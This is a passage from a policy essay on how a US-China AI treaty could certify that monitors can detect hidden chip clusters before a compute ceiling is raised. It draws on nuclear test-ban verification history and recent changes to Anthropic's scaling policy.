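A referee would set up clusters at secret sites, each of the size that the monitors claim they can find, and give the inspectors a fixed time to search. If the chance of finding each cluster is p and the trials are independent, the chance of finding all n of them is pⁿ. Supporting a claim of at least 90% detection with 95% confidence takes enough trials that a system with a true rate of 90% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time:

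0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

So the parties need a minimum of 29 trials, with no misses. They could also agree beforehand to tolerate a miss or two, but they would then need more trials.

| Detection rate to support, at 95% confidence | Trials if no misses | Trials if one miss | Trials if two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

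A system that finds 95% of clusters has only a 23% chance of getting through 29 trials without a miss, so good monitors will often fail and need a retest. But retests also give bad monitors more chances to pass. A system with a true rate of 90% has about a 5% chance of a perfect score on each attempt, and a 38% chance of getting at least one in ten attempts. The parties would have to limit the number of attempts or count the trials from every attempt.

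The referee has to penalise false alarms too, since inspectors who flagged every building in the country would find every cluster. The simplest way is to allow only as many site visits as a real search could make. The inspectors also shouldn't know how many clusters there are, and some of the regions they search should contain none.

The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. If the referee disguises all 29 clusters as refrigerated warehouses, inspectors who learn to recognise one will probably recognise the rest, and governments will have learned little about whether inspectors can find clusters underneath office blocks. Testing six kinds of disguise 29 times each would take 174 trials.

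Small samples can also make monitoring look worse than it is. The satellite classifier that Clymer tested missed all four data centres in its sample that drew less than 10 MW. But a system that finds half of such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't show that satellites are useless below 10 MW.

### A state is not a referee

A government that wants to cheat will choose the best hiding method it has, so testing inspectors against randomly chosen methods can overstate their chance of catching it. Suppose inspectors always find clusters hidden by nine of ten methods, and find those hidden by the tenth half the time. Their average is 95%, but a government that knows this will use the tenth method and face only a 50% chance of discovery. The certificate should therefore report the inspectors' worst result against any method, which requires people who are good at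 inventing methods. A referee could pay a team to hide clusters, and pay more for each month a cluster stays hidden.

A blind test could overestimate monitoring, because even a well-paid team can't do everything a government can. The team can't falsify a country's electricity records, close the airspace over a site or put the site inside a military base, and it has months to prepare where a government might have years. The test could also underestimate monitoring that relies heavily on whistleblowers and spies. A real covert project would employ engineers who might defect, and foreign intelligence agencies might intercept its messages, while a test cluster has few staff, none of whom has much reason to inform on it. Overestimating monitoring seems the bigger danger when a government has years to prepare.

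Amodo offers the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as a model for AI. American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear explosion in Kazakhstan, and Soviet scientists measured an American one in Nevada. This helped resolve a dispute about how to measure yields, and the 150-kiloton limit the two governments had agreed to in 1974 came into force in 1990. It is encouraging that rivals agreed to test their methods on each other's territory. But the host had announced each explosion and wasn't trying to conceal it, so the experiment didn't test whether the other side could detect a secret one.

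### Counting what is missing

Chip accounting avoids much of this difficulty because its result is a number of missing chips:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips destroyed − chips that inspectors have located

If the production records are right, no hidden cluster can be larger than the remainder. Governments could then raise the ceiling when the remainder fell below an agreed number, without having to predict how a rival might hide a cluster.

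Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If they picked about 6,000 declared chips at random and found them all where the records placed them, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.05% of the declared chips were missing. For a stock of 20.2 million, that is about 10,000 chips. The check would take little work, but it would leave out any chips that owners never declared.

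Chips that inspectors haven't located are the main problem. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that could be declared. Even if inspectors located all of it, about 202,000 chips would remain unlocated. Because smuggling into China is so hard to estimate, the number of unlocated chips would start out large and uncertain.

A large amount of unaccounted-for material doesn't prove that anyone is cheating. In 2003 Japanese officials said that a plant at Tokai, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel, couldn't account for 206 kilograms of it, about 3% of what it had separated since 1977. They later cut the figure to 59 kilograms by improving their estimates. Nuclear inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for a bomb, so the original gap was enough for about 25 bombs, and it came from measurement difficulties.

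Chips are easier to count than plutonium, but they break and have to be disposed of. If 5% of a stock of 20 million failed each year and 1% of the disposal records were false, 10,000 chips could disappear annually. Inspectors would therefore have to witness the destruction of failed chips. Chip audits would also need blind tests, in which a referee removes some chips from a declared site, or swaps them for dummies, to see whether the auditors notice. The table of trials above applies to these planted errors as well as to planted clusters.

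### Readiness under the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is the best-known attempt to make an arms agreement depend on working verification. Under Article IV, the verification system "shall be capable of meeting the verification requirements of this Treaty" when the treaty enters into force. The article doesn't set a minimum explosive yield that the system must be able to detect or a required probability of detection.

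The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty lists 321 monitoring stations, and the organisation building the network certifies each one when it meets the technical specifications. Most stations are now certified. A certificate shows that a station's instruments work, but governments also need to know how small an explosion the whole network can recognise.

Scientists began rehearsing that larger job long before the treaty. An international group of seismologists, set up in Geneva in 1976, ran a first trial in 1984, in which countries exchanged measurements from their seismic records. In a second trial, in 1991, they exchanged the recordings themselves through four data centres. That experience led the group to redesign the system around one centre that would receive data continuously. The group began testing the new design in 1995, while diplomats were still negotiating, and it developed into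 the network that the treaty uses. These trials were much more useful than a single pass-or-fail test would have been, because the early ones changed the design.

Earthquakes also gave the seismologists thousands of free test events a year. AI monitors have nothing quite as good. The nearest equivalent would be for inspectors to search for ordinary commercial data centres they haven't been told about, using only the methods a treaty would permit. This would cost little, but it would test them only on sites that nobody had hidden.

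Readiness has not brought the treaty into force, because that requires ratification by 44 named countries. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, some senators doubted that it could be verified. The US National Academies have since reviewed that question twice.

The Academies' 2002 report, *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, concluded that a complete network could reliably detect and identify underground explosions in hard rock down to 0.1 kilotons anywhere in Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, provided no one tried to muffle them. Allowing for evasion, the panel judged that nobody could confidently hide an explosion larger than one or two kilotons. Concealment therefore raised the size that might escape detection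 by a factor of ten to twenty.

The second review, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), found that the network had a 90% chance of detecting unmuffled explosions well below one kiloton worldwide. It also found that a country testing in secret would have to stay below one kiloton to keep its chance of detection at or below 10% in the same four regions, even if it set off the bomb in a cavity that fully muffled it. The panel assumed that monitors would also use regional stations and calibrate them properly.

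An AI certificate ought to include both kinds of figure. Suppose the chance of finding a cluster within a year rises from 10% at 300 H100s to 90% at 3,000. The monitors' detection limit at 90% is then 3,000, but a government that will accept only a one-in-ten risk of exposure has to stay at or below 300, while a reckless one might try 2,000. The ceiling should depend partly on how much risk the rival is likely to accept, which testing can't determine. The Academies' reviews didn't settle the political argument either, and the Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

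### Transition Day

The Iran nuclear deal tied one stage of sanctions relief to a finding by inspectors. This stage, called Transition Day, would arrive when the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful use, or eight years after the deal's adoption, whichever came first. The European Union would then lift more of its sanctions, and the US government would ask Congress to repeal others. Iran would seek to ratify an agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

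The date protects a government under restrictions from an inspectorate that never reaches a verdict. But it also means that a favorable finding only brings relief sooner. Iran could fail to satisfy the inspectors for eight years and still be due the same relief on 18 October 2023.

The agency had not reached its conclusion by then, but United Nations restrictions on Iran's missile activities expired anyway because they were set to end on the same date. They would have stayed in place if their expiry had depended only on the agency's conclusion. Britain, France and Germany departed from the schedule and refused to lift the sanctions that were due to end, arguing that Iran had broken the deal.

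Suppose an AI treaty raised its ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP once monitors had passed the 29-cluster test, or on 1 January 2032 if they hadn't. Companies would have some reason to help the monitors pass early, but much less as 2032 approached, and a government that obstructed every test would only delay the increase until then. If the ceiling rose only after the monitors had passed and the date had arrived, neither problem would arise, but companies would lose the guarantee of an increase by 2032. The drafters could partly make up for this by setting a deadline for the certifier to run the test and publish a verdict.

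An expiry date for the permission is also useful. Algorithmic progress could use up even a tenfold safety margin in about 15 months, so a certificate valid for more than a year would be hard to defend. When the certificate expired, the ceiling would drop back unless monitors had passed a new, harder test, so a deadlock would lower it.

### Who should decide

Each government could judge the evidence for itself. In Plan A, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, every country regulates its own companies and can check on other countries, with no global regulator. Scher and colleagues likewise want parties to be able to verify compliance to their own satisfaction, and their draft supports independent checking by the United States and China. A government that makes its own assessment can use secret intelligence it would never show a rival. American assessments of test-ban monitoring drew on such intelligence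 because the US government's own sensors are better than the international network in the places it cares about most. But a rival can't check a verdict based on secret evidence, and companies can't predict it.

In a joint technical body, scientists from both sides would at least be arguing over the same data. The seismologists in Geneva did this for twenty years, even when relations were at their worst in the 1980s, but it probably helped that they had no power over the limits on testing. A country will be more careful about whom it appoints if the body's statistics determine whether it may train larger models.

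An outside panel has less reason than the builders of a monitoring system to defend it. Enough specialists exist to fill one, since Harack's report drew contributors from about twenty institutions, including MIRI and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. But the National Academies' two reviews were ten years apart, and an AI panel would have to report at least once a year. It would also need Chinese members and access to evidence that companies and intelligence agencies prefer to keep secret. METR had trouble getting permission to publish such evidence from one company.

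The remaining option is an automatic formula, in which the test score sets the ceiling. For example, finding 29 out of 29 clusters of 1,000 H100s might raise the ceiling to 10^25 FLOP. Companies would know exactly how much an improvement would raise the ceiling, so this option gives them the strongest incentive to build better monitoring. Somebody would still need to hide the clusters and score the results, so the argument would shift to who should do that. The formula would also miss anything its designers hadn't thought of. If a new training method made 1,000 chips as useful as 10,000 had been, the formula would still set the same ceiling.

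Raising the permitted level of training should probably be harder than lowering it, because a mistaken increase is so difficult to undo. An increase would need a passed test and the consent of both governments. A cut would follow automatically when a certificate expired or a test went badly. A government with the best models might welcome cuts, since they would make it harder for others to catch up, so the certifier must be someone neither government controls.

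### What the treaty drafts provide

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the parties change its thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect. An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, governs the agreement and can admit others. The number of parties needed for a change is deliberately small so that the agreement can respond quickly. With only two members, even a simple majority requires both, so either could block an increase or a cut in the thresholds. Under majority voting, adding a third member would allow the United States or China to be outvoted, which neither seems likely to accept.

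Scher and colleagues base their thresholds mostly on danger, so a certificate showing that monitors could find smaller clusters would be relevant to the Council but would not entitle anyone to a higher ceiling.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote a shorter treaty in 2023. It initially bans AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the ceiling in Miotti's later *A Narrow Path*, and regulates those above 10^21. The parties would meet at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, but an international agency, which they would negotiate after signing, would be responsible for adjusting both numbers. The treaty gives no voting rule for the meetings or the agency, and doesn't settle what happens if the two disagree. It takes effect 60 days after the second country ratifies it, so the ban could be in force for years before there was an agency to adjust it.

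The agency may lift the ban if it has "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This very demanding condition is about safety, so better monitoring alone would never meet it. There is no test for lowering the threshold, only an acknowledgement that dangerous systems will need less compute over time.

The definitions would also need fixing before anyone could certify a gain in monitoring. Miotti and Wasil's treaty defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Under a literal reading, a training run in an 8-bit format wouldn't count towards the ceiling, however large it was.

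### Grading readiness today

Nobody has certified any part of AI monitoring in the sense used here, but Amodo Design has begun publishing status reports that grade the parts. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the grades for systems that check work at declared data centres by recomputing some of it. The underlying algorithms have progressed well, but four other parts are "not on track": the security of the recomputing servers, the reporting of results, assurance that network taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of recomputation, in which hired experts try to defeat the system, hasn't started.

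Many of these grades are low, which is to Amodo's credit, since the company is building some of the parts itself. Its pilot system combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo describes progress as a series of steps toward greater robustness and precision. The grades are useful for deciding what to fund next, but they can't set a ceiling on training, because no one can convert "on track" into a number of FLOP or a chance of catching a cheat.

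Lucid, a startup that makes verification tools, is preparing something closer to a proper test. It will fit monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute, while the institute's cluster runs its normal work. The equipment has to support claims about where the chips are, what they are being used for, and which model is loaded. The institute will control the attacks and keep its test plan from Lucid. Its team will try, among other things, to forge power readings and smuggle data through the network. The two sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts, and the results will be published even if they are bad.

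Lucid has also announced its criteria for success. The equipment must estimate computation from power use to within 10%, and detect unauthorised movement of the chips and network traffic above the approved level. Lucid must also repair every serious vulnerability that the attackers find. Setting targets in advance is good practice, but these are modest compared with any of the proposed ceilings. At a data centre with 100,000 H100s, an error of 10% could hide the work of 10,000 chips, or about 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. Lucid acknowledges that the project will take 18 months, that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the equipment can't check undeclared chips.

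### The trial to run first

A trial would be most informative now if it focused on undeclared chips. It is still unclear whether a government could hide 100,000 H100s or only about 10,000, and the lowest enforceable ceiling on training is ten times higher if it could hide 100,000.

A government could start with 28 sites in its own country or an ally's, each drawing 5 MW, about as much electricity as 5,000 H100s use. An independent team would disguise 14 of them as well as it could and leave the rest looking like ordinary data centres. Inspectors would have six months to look for all 28, using satellites, electricity records and a limited number of visits. Comparing the share found in each group would show how much disguise helps.

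The sites could use electric heaters instead of AI chips, since heaters draw the same power and need the same cooling. At $80 a megawatt-hour, running all 28 sites for six months would use about $49 million of electricity, on top of the cost of buildings and cooling equipment. Filling them with H100s at 2025 prices would cost about $4.4 billion. With heaters, however, inspectors couldn't trace chip sales or question engineers, so the trial would test only the search for buildings.

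If the inspectors found all 14 disguised sites, that would support a detection rate of at least 80% against those disguises. If they found three or fewer, the true rate would very probably be below half. If they also missed most of the ordinary sites, satellites and electricity records couldn't be relied on to find sites of 5,000 H100s even when nobody is hiding them. Either the United States or China could run the trial without the other's permission and have the result before negotiations began.

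## Who gains from misstating what monitoring can do

If a successful trial of monitoring raised the ceiling on training, AI companies could train larger models as soon as the result came out, so they would prefer an optimistic reading of the evidence. Under the 1960 test-ban proposal, better detection would have lowered the threshold, so people who wanted to keep testing preferred a pessimistic reading. In each case, people who want the activity to stop have the opposite interest.

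| | People who want the activity to continue gain by | People who want it to stop gain by |
|---|---|---|
| Better detection tightens the ban | Understating detection | Overstating detection |
| Better detection raises the ceiling | Overstating detection | Understating detection |

People's interests can affect what they say monitoring can do, even if nobody lies. Jacobson and Stein, who interviewed most of the American scientists involved in the test-ban talks, concluded that a scientist can answer an uncertain question in many ways without loss of integrity. The answer depends partly on the scientist's politics, and a politician who hears a precise number can't easily tell how much politics affected it.

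Pessimistic claims about monitoring are also harder to refute, since a sceptic only needs to describe a way of cheating that nobody has ruled out. A critic could refute the claim that inspectors can find any cluster of 1,000 H100s by producing one they missed. But if nobody tries, an exaggerated claim could stand for years.

### Muffled bombs and miscounted earthquakes

After the first fully contained underground test, in September 1957, the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for developing American nuclear weapons, announced that instruments had detected it no more than 250 miles away. Scientists who knew this was wrong protested, and the commission raised the distance to about 2,300 miles because of a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the same recording contained many other signals of similar size that day, so the corrected claim was doubtful too.

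The next argument was about muffling. In a large enough cavity, an explosion only flexes the surrounding rock instead of crushing it, so much less energy goes into seismic waves. Albert Latter calculated a reduction of up to 300 times. He had recently written a book with Edward Teller, the best-known scientific opponent of a test ban. In March 1959 a government panel under Lloyd Berkner estimated that a tester could probably reduce the apparent yield only about tenfold. Experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 supported Latter's theory but gave a factor below 300. In 1963 Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist whose 1959 estimates had alarmed Congress, still told it that the factor could be 200. Opponents of a ban could use the theory whether or not anyone could dig the cavity.

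The earthquake estimates were easier to check. According to *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (FAS Newsletter, 1963), witnesses at congressional hearings in March 1963 reported a third to half as many Soviet earthquakes resembling a test of a given size as experts had expected. The experts had extrapolated their figures from records of 1932 and 1936. Richards and Zavales list several such corrections.

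| Quantity | Estimate around 1960 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year worldwide of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.75 | 100 | 40 |
| Shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 | 600 | 170 |
| Smallest magnitude that a dense world network reliably detects | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5, with fewer stations |

All four errors made monitoring look worse than it was. This is consistent with an incentive to understate what monitoring can do, although the errors aren't independent, because the Soviet and worldwide counts are related and two of the figures come from Romney's testimony.

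Better numbers weakened the case for inspections. Of the 170 earthquakes above magnitude 4.0, seismologists expected to definitely identify 20 and to have some evidence about another 75. By then the United States was asking for seven inspections a year. Senator Thomas Dodd was still not persuaded, and in a letter the newsletter reprinted, he argued that methods of deception were advancing faster than methods of detection and that further tests might restore the American lead in nuclear weapons. He said he would vote for a treaty with a reliable system of detection, but it's hard to know what would have satisfied him.

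### The 150-kiloton treaty

When the US was planning the 1974 treaty on underground nuclear tests, the director of its arms control agency recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. President Nixon arrived in Moscow with an offer of 100, and the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150. Stations abroad could easily monitor any of these limits. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) therefore think that the Americans most likely chose 150 because it would barely affect their weapons programme.

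Monitors had no trouble detecting explosions of this size, but they had to estimate the yield. They first measured the height A and the period T of the largest swing in the opening seconds of the P wave, which is the fastest seismic wave:

magnitude = log₁₀(A / T) + distance correction

After averaging the results from many stations, they converted magnitude into yield with constants a and b from explosions of known size:

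magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons) + bias correction

The known explosions were in Nevada and the Sahara. As the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains, the rock deep beneath Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan is old, cold and solid, so a Soviet explosion sent out a stronger signal than an American one of the same yield. American officials had seen the same effect in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in 1965.

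The constants that the US government used are secret, but Richards and Zavales give published formulas for both sites:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield)

Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

A test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula without a correction gets roughly 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. With half the proper correction, the estimate is still about 265 kilotons.

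When the limit on nuclear test yields took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it, and the Carter administration protested privately. In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a bias correction. It recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test, and the government adopted roughly that. From 1981 the US government publicly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations on failure to account properly for the geology.

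Sceptics thought the correction itself was politically motivated. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had used it to reclassify tests that had appeared to be about 300 kilotons as legal. The suspicion was reasonable, because Carter wanted a complete test ban, but the correction was sound and, if anything, too small.

Officials also misused the remaining uncertainty. Monitoring was accurate to within a factor of two, so 95% of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only a 1-in-40 chance of measuring 150 or less, and if the errors were random, two such tests had a 1-in-1,600 chance of both measuring that low. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above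 the 150-kiloton limit. When the Office of Technology Assessment applied the same methods to American tests, about as many had central estimates above it.

### How the dispute ended

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismology with CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens gives the yield. The administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that seismic stations could do about as well once calibrated with explosions of known yield.

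Press reports said that in the 1988 joint experiment, CORRTEX measured the American test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have broken the treaty, while the Soviet news agency gave a seismic estimate of 140. American officials said the test was clearly below the limit. The CORRTEX reading was within its stated margin of error, so the experiment mainly showed that an accurate method could also make a legal test look like a violation.

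The two governments also exchanged yields from past tests that June, which gave seismologists the calibration they had lacked. In its 1990 report on Soviet compliance, the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that past evidence suggested some tests had exceeded the limit. A new protocol provided for CORRTEX-style measurements and for seismic monitoring of every test planned above 50 kilotons. Ratification followed on 11 December 1990, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Even then, the administration wanted an unspecified period of experience with the protocol before considering further restrictions.

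### Were the sceptics sincere?

In 1959 most doubts about detecting underground nuclear tests were probably sincere. Seismologists had useful data from only three underground explosions. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, helped present the theory that explosions could be muffled to avoid detection to the Soviet delegation, which accepted that it was valid on paper. The Defense Department, which wanted to keep testing, also paid for much of the research that later undermined its case.

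Some results did favour the sceptics. In December 1961 American scientists exploded a three-kiloton bomb about 350 metres underground in New Mexico. The usual analysis put the source 130 kilometres down, deep enough to pass for an earthquake. The estimated position was also so far off that the Soviet Union's proposed inspection rules would not have let inspectors visit the real site.

The record from the 1980s is harder to defend. In 1987 members of Congress proposed installing 12 seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which seemed willing to accept them. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that officials hoping to slow progress towards a complete test ban saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. CORRTEX needs preparation at an announced site, so it can't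 detect a secret test, and working on it took time away from work on monitoring a complete ban.

But the weapons establishment didn't always exaggerate the danger. Livermore, one of the two main weapons laboratories, was among the first to conclude from the statistics that the Soviet Union was observing the 150-kiloton limit. Supporters of a complete ban also helped to delay the calibration data, which the treaty provided for after ratification. Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he feared that opponents would attach conditions.

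### Evidence for overstatement

Apparently no arms control treaty has ever permitted more of a dangerous activity because monitoring improved, so there is little evidence for this kind of overstatement. In the test-ban talks, the only examples come from people who wanted a ban. Jacobson and Stein suspect that in 1958 the American advisers' hopes for a more orderly world made them too confident about detection. The Soviet Union insisted that its rivals' instruments outside Soviet territory were good enough, which would have spared it inspections. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes Khrushchev's later admission that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position."

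AI companies, which have written conditions for their own training, are a looser comparison. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it as committing the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024 and twice in 2025. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, released on 24 February 2026, no longer contained the commitment to pause.

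Anthropic attributed the change to heightened competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers further changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons, although these changes didn't necessarily loosen them.

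Anthropic removed the condition openly, so the case doesn't show a company exaggerating its safeguards. Anthropic could also act alone, whereas removing a condition from a treaty would require other governments to agree. The case does show that a developer may abandon a burdensome condition, without claiming to have met it, if competitors aren't bound by the same rule. A treaty that covered all the main developers would remove that excuse.

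*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause applies only to release, and Anthropic could end it whenever it chose.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a closer parallel to certification. In February the company set itself the goal of finding ways around its safeguards on chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. It built an automated system, compared the results, and declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The claim may well be accurate, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and announced the result itself. A treaty would have to avoid that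 arrangement if a larger training run depended on the result.

### When both rivals want to train more

A government that fears its rival has hidden clusters has good reason to question any claim that inspectors would find them. But under the rule, both governments would also gain from a higher training ceiling. If both badly wanted larger models, each could accept a weak certificate, particularly if it had a hidden cluster of its own that a better search might find.

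The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's population. If an AI catastrophe threatened everyone equally and the two governments counted only their own citizens, they would ignore about four-fifths of the expected deaths. They should still fear a disaster that could kill everyone, but they are more likely to neglect a small risk, or one they expect to harm mainly other countries.

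The 1974 treaty is the nearest precedent. It took effect almost two years after it was signed, which gave both sides time to test large weapons. The Americans tested designs with two to seven times the permitted yield. Each government assumed that the other had also collected the data it needed, so neither worried much about errors in measuring later tests. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons designers, like their American counterparts, later welcomed CORRTEX because it diverted pressure for a complete ban.

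While developers of monitoring tools depend on grants, they gain by describing a problem as unsolved but solvable. American seismologists benefited from that position. Before 1960, their basic research received about $0.7 million a year in national support. The Berkner panel recommended about $18 million a year for improvements, and the government spent that much. Once a certificate would lead to large equipment orders, a developer would gain more by calling its tool finished. AI companies might also build some of the tools, since they have the engineers, and they would profit from both the sale and the higher limit on training. If only their staff understand a tool, governments will struggle to find an independent assessor.

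### Remedies, and how to test them

If each government had a veto, either could block an increase it distrusted, and deadlock would leave the ceiling low. (At Geneva the Soviet Union wanted a veto over inspections, which is much worse because a government suspected of cheating could block the inspection.) A government would show that the veto was useful if it blocked an increase that its own companies wanted. But the veto would do nothing if both governments wanted the increase. An American and British draft of 1962 proposed a commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned members to set standards for monitoring. An AI treaty could require four of seven neutral members to approve a higher ceiling, though the United States and China might refuse this arrangement. The Western powers rejected the non-aligned countries' suggestion that the whole commission decide which suspicious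 events to inspect.

Paying people to find failures gives somebody a reason to challenge an optimistic certificate. They would gain by making monitoring look bad, but they would have to produce a cluster that inspectors had missed. Under that rule, Latter would have been paid nothing for his cavity idea until somebody dug one. Companies might pay a team to keep quiet, so the treaty should fund several. If three independent teams each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will find it, and a company would have to buy off all three. To see whether the payments work, governments could compare the outsiders' discoveries with those of the tool's own developers, much as Anthropic did with its bug bounty, but with someone other than the developers making the comparison.

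Independent panels can be right and still have little influence. The advisory panel for the Office of Technology Assessment's study included academic seismologists, scientists from the weapons laboratories and a former head of the CIA. Administration witnesses called the study flawed but supplied no technical evidence when Congress asked for it. A panel's finding therefore needs legal force, such as a rule that the ceiling on training can't rise without the panel's finding. The panel should also publish its best estimate separately from any safety margin. In 1977 the Air Force's panel combined the two, and the added margin made legal tests look like violations. A panel is working if later evidence shows that its estimates were too high about as often as too low.

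A delay between certification and the increase gives critics time to find mistakes. If they have a 10% chance each month of exposing a false certificate, they have a 47% chance of exposing it within six months and a 72% chance within a year. But a longer delay requires more sensitive monitoring, because the compute needed for a forbidden capability may fall sixfold in a year. Monitors would have to show at the start that they could find clusters about 2.4 times smaller to allow for a six-month delay, or six times smaller for a year. Even a year may be too short, since the earthquake estimates of 1959 lasted about three years and the half-size bias correction lasted more than a decade. Governments could judge the delay by counting how many errors are found during it and how many are found only later.

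If the ceiling on training falls automatically after a failed test, nobody has to persuade two reluctant governments to lower it. A single missed cluster shouldn't trigger a cut. If the trigger were at least seven misses out of 29 clusters, a system that finds 90% of clusters would trigger a cut only 2% of the time, while one that had deteriorated to 60% would trigger it 98% of the time. Companies would have a strong reason to want easy tests, so they must have no say in designing or scoring them. The remedy would have worked if, after a failed test, the ceiling fell on schedule and companies stopped training above it.

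Governments could also test these remedies on claims they know to be false. An organiser could prepare 20 certification files from real tests and secretly inflate ten of them, for example by leaving out clusters that inspectors missed. The people presenting the files would earn a bonus for every approval. One group of reviewers would have paid critics and extra time, and another would have neither. If the first group rejected nine of the ten inflated files and the second rejected only three, a gap that large would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The first group would also have to approve most of the honest files, because reviewers could catch every inflated file simply by rejecting everything. The exercise would be cheap, but it couldn't reproduce the pressure on reviewers when two governments both want them to approve a claim.
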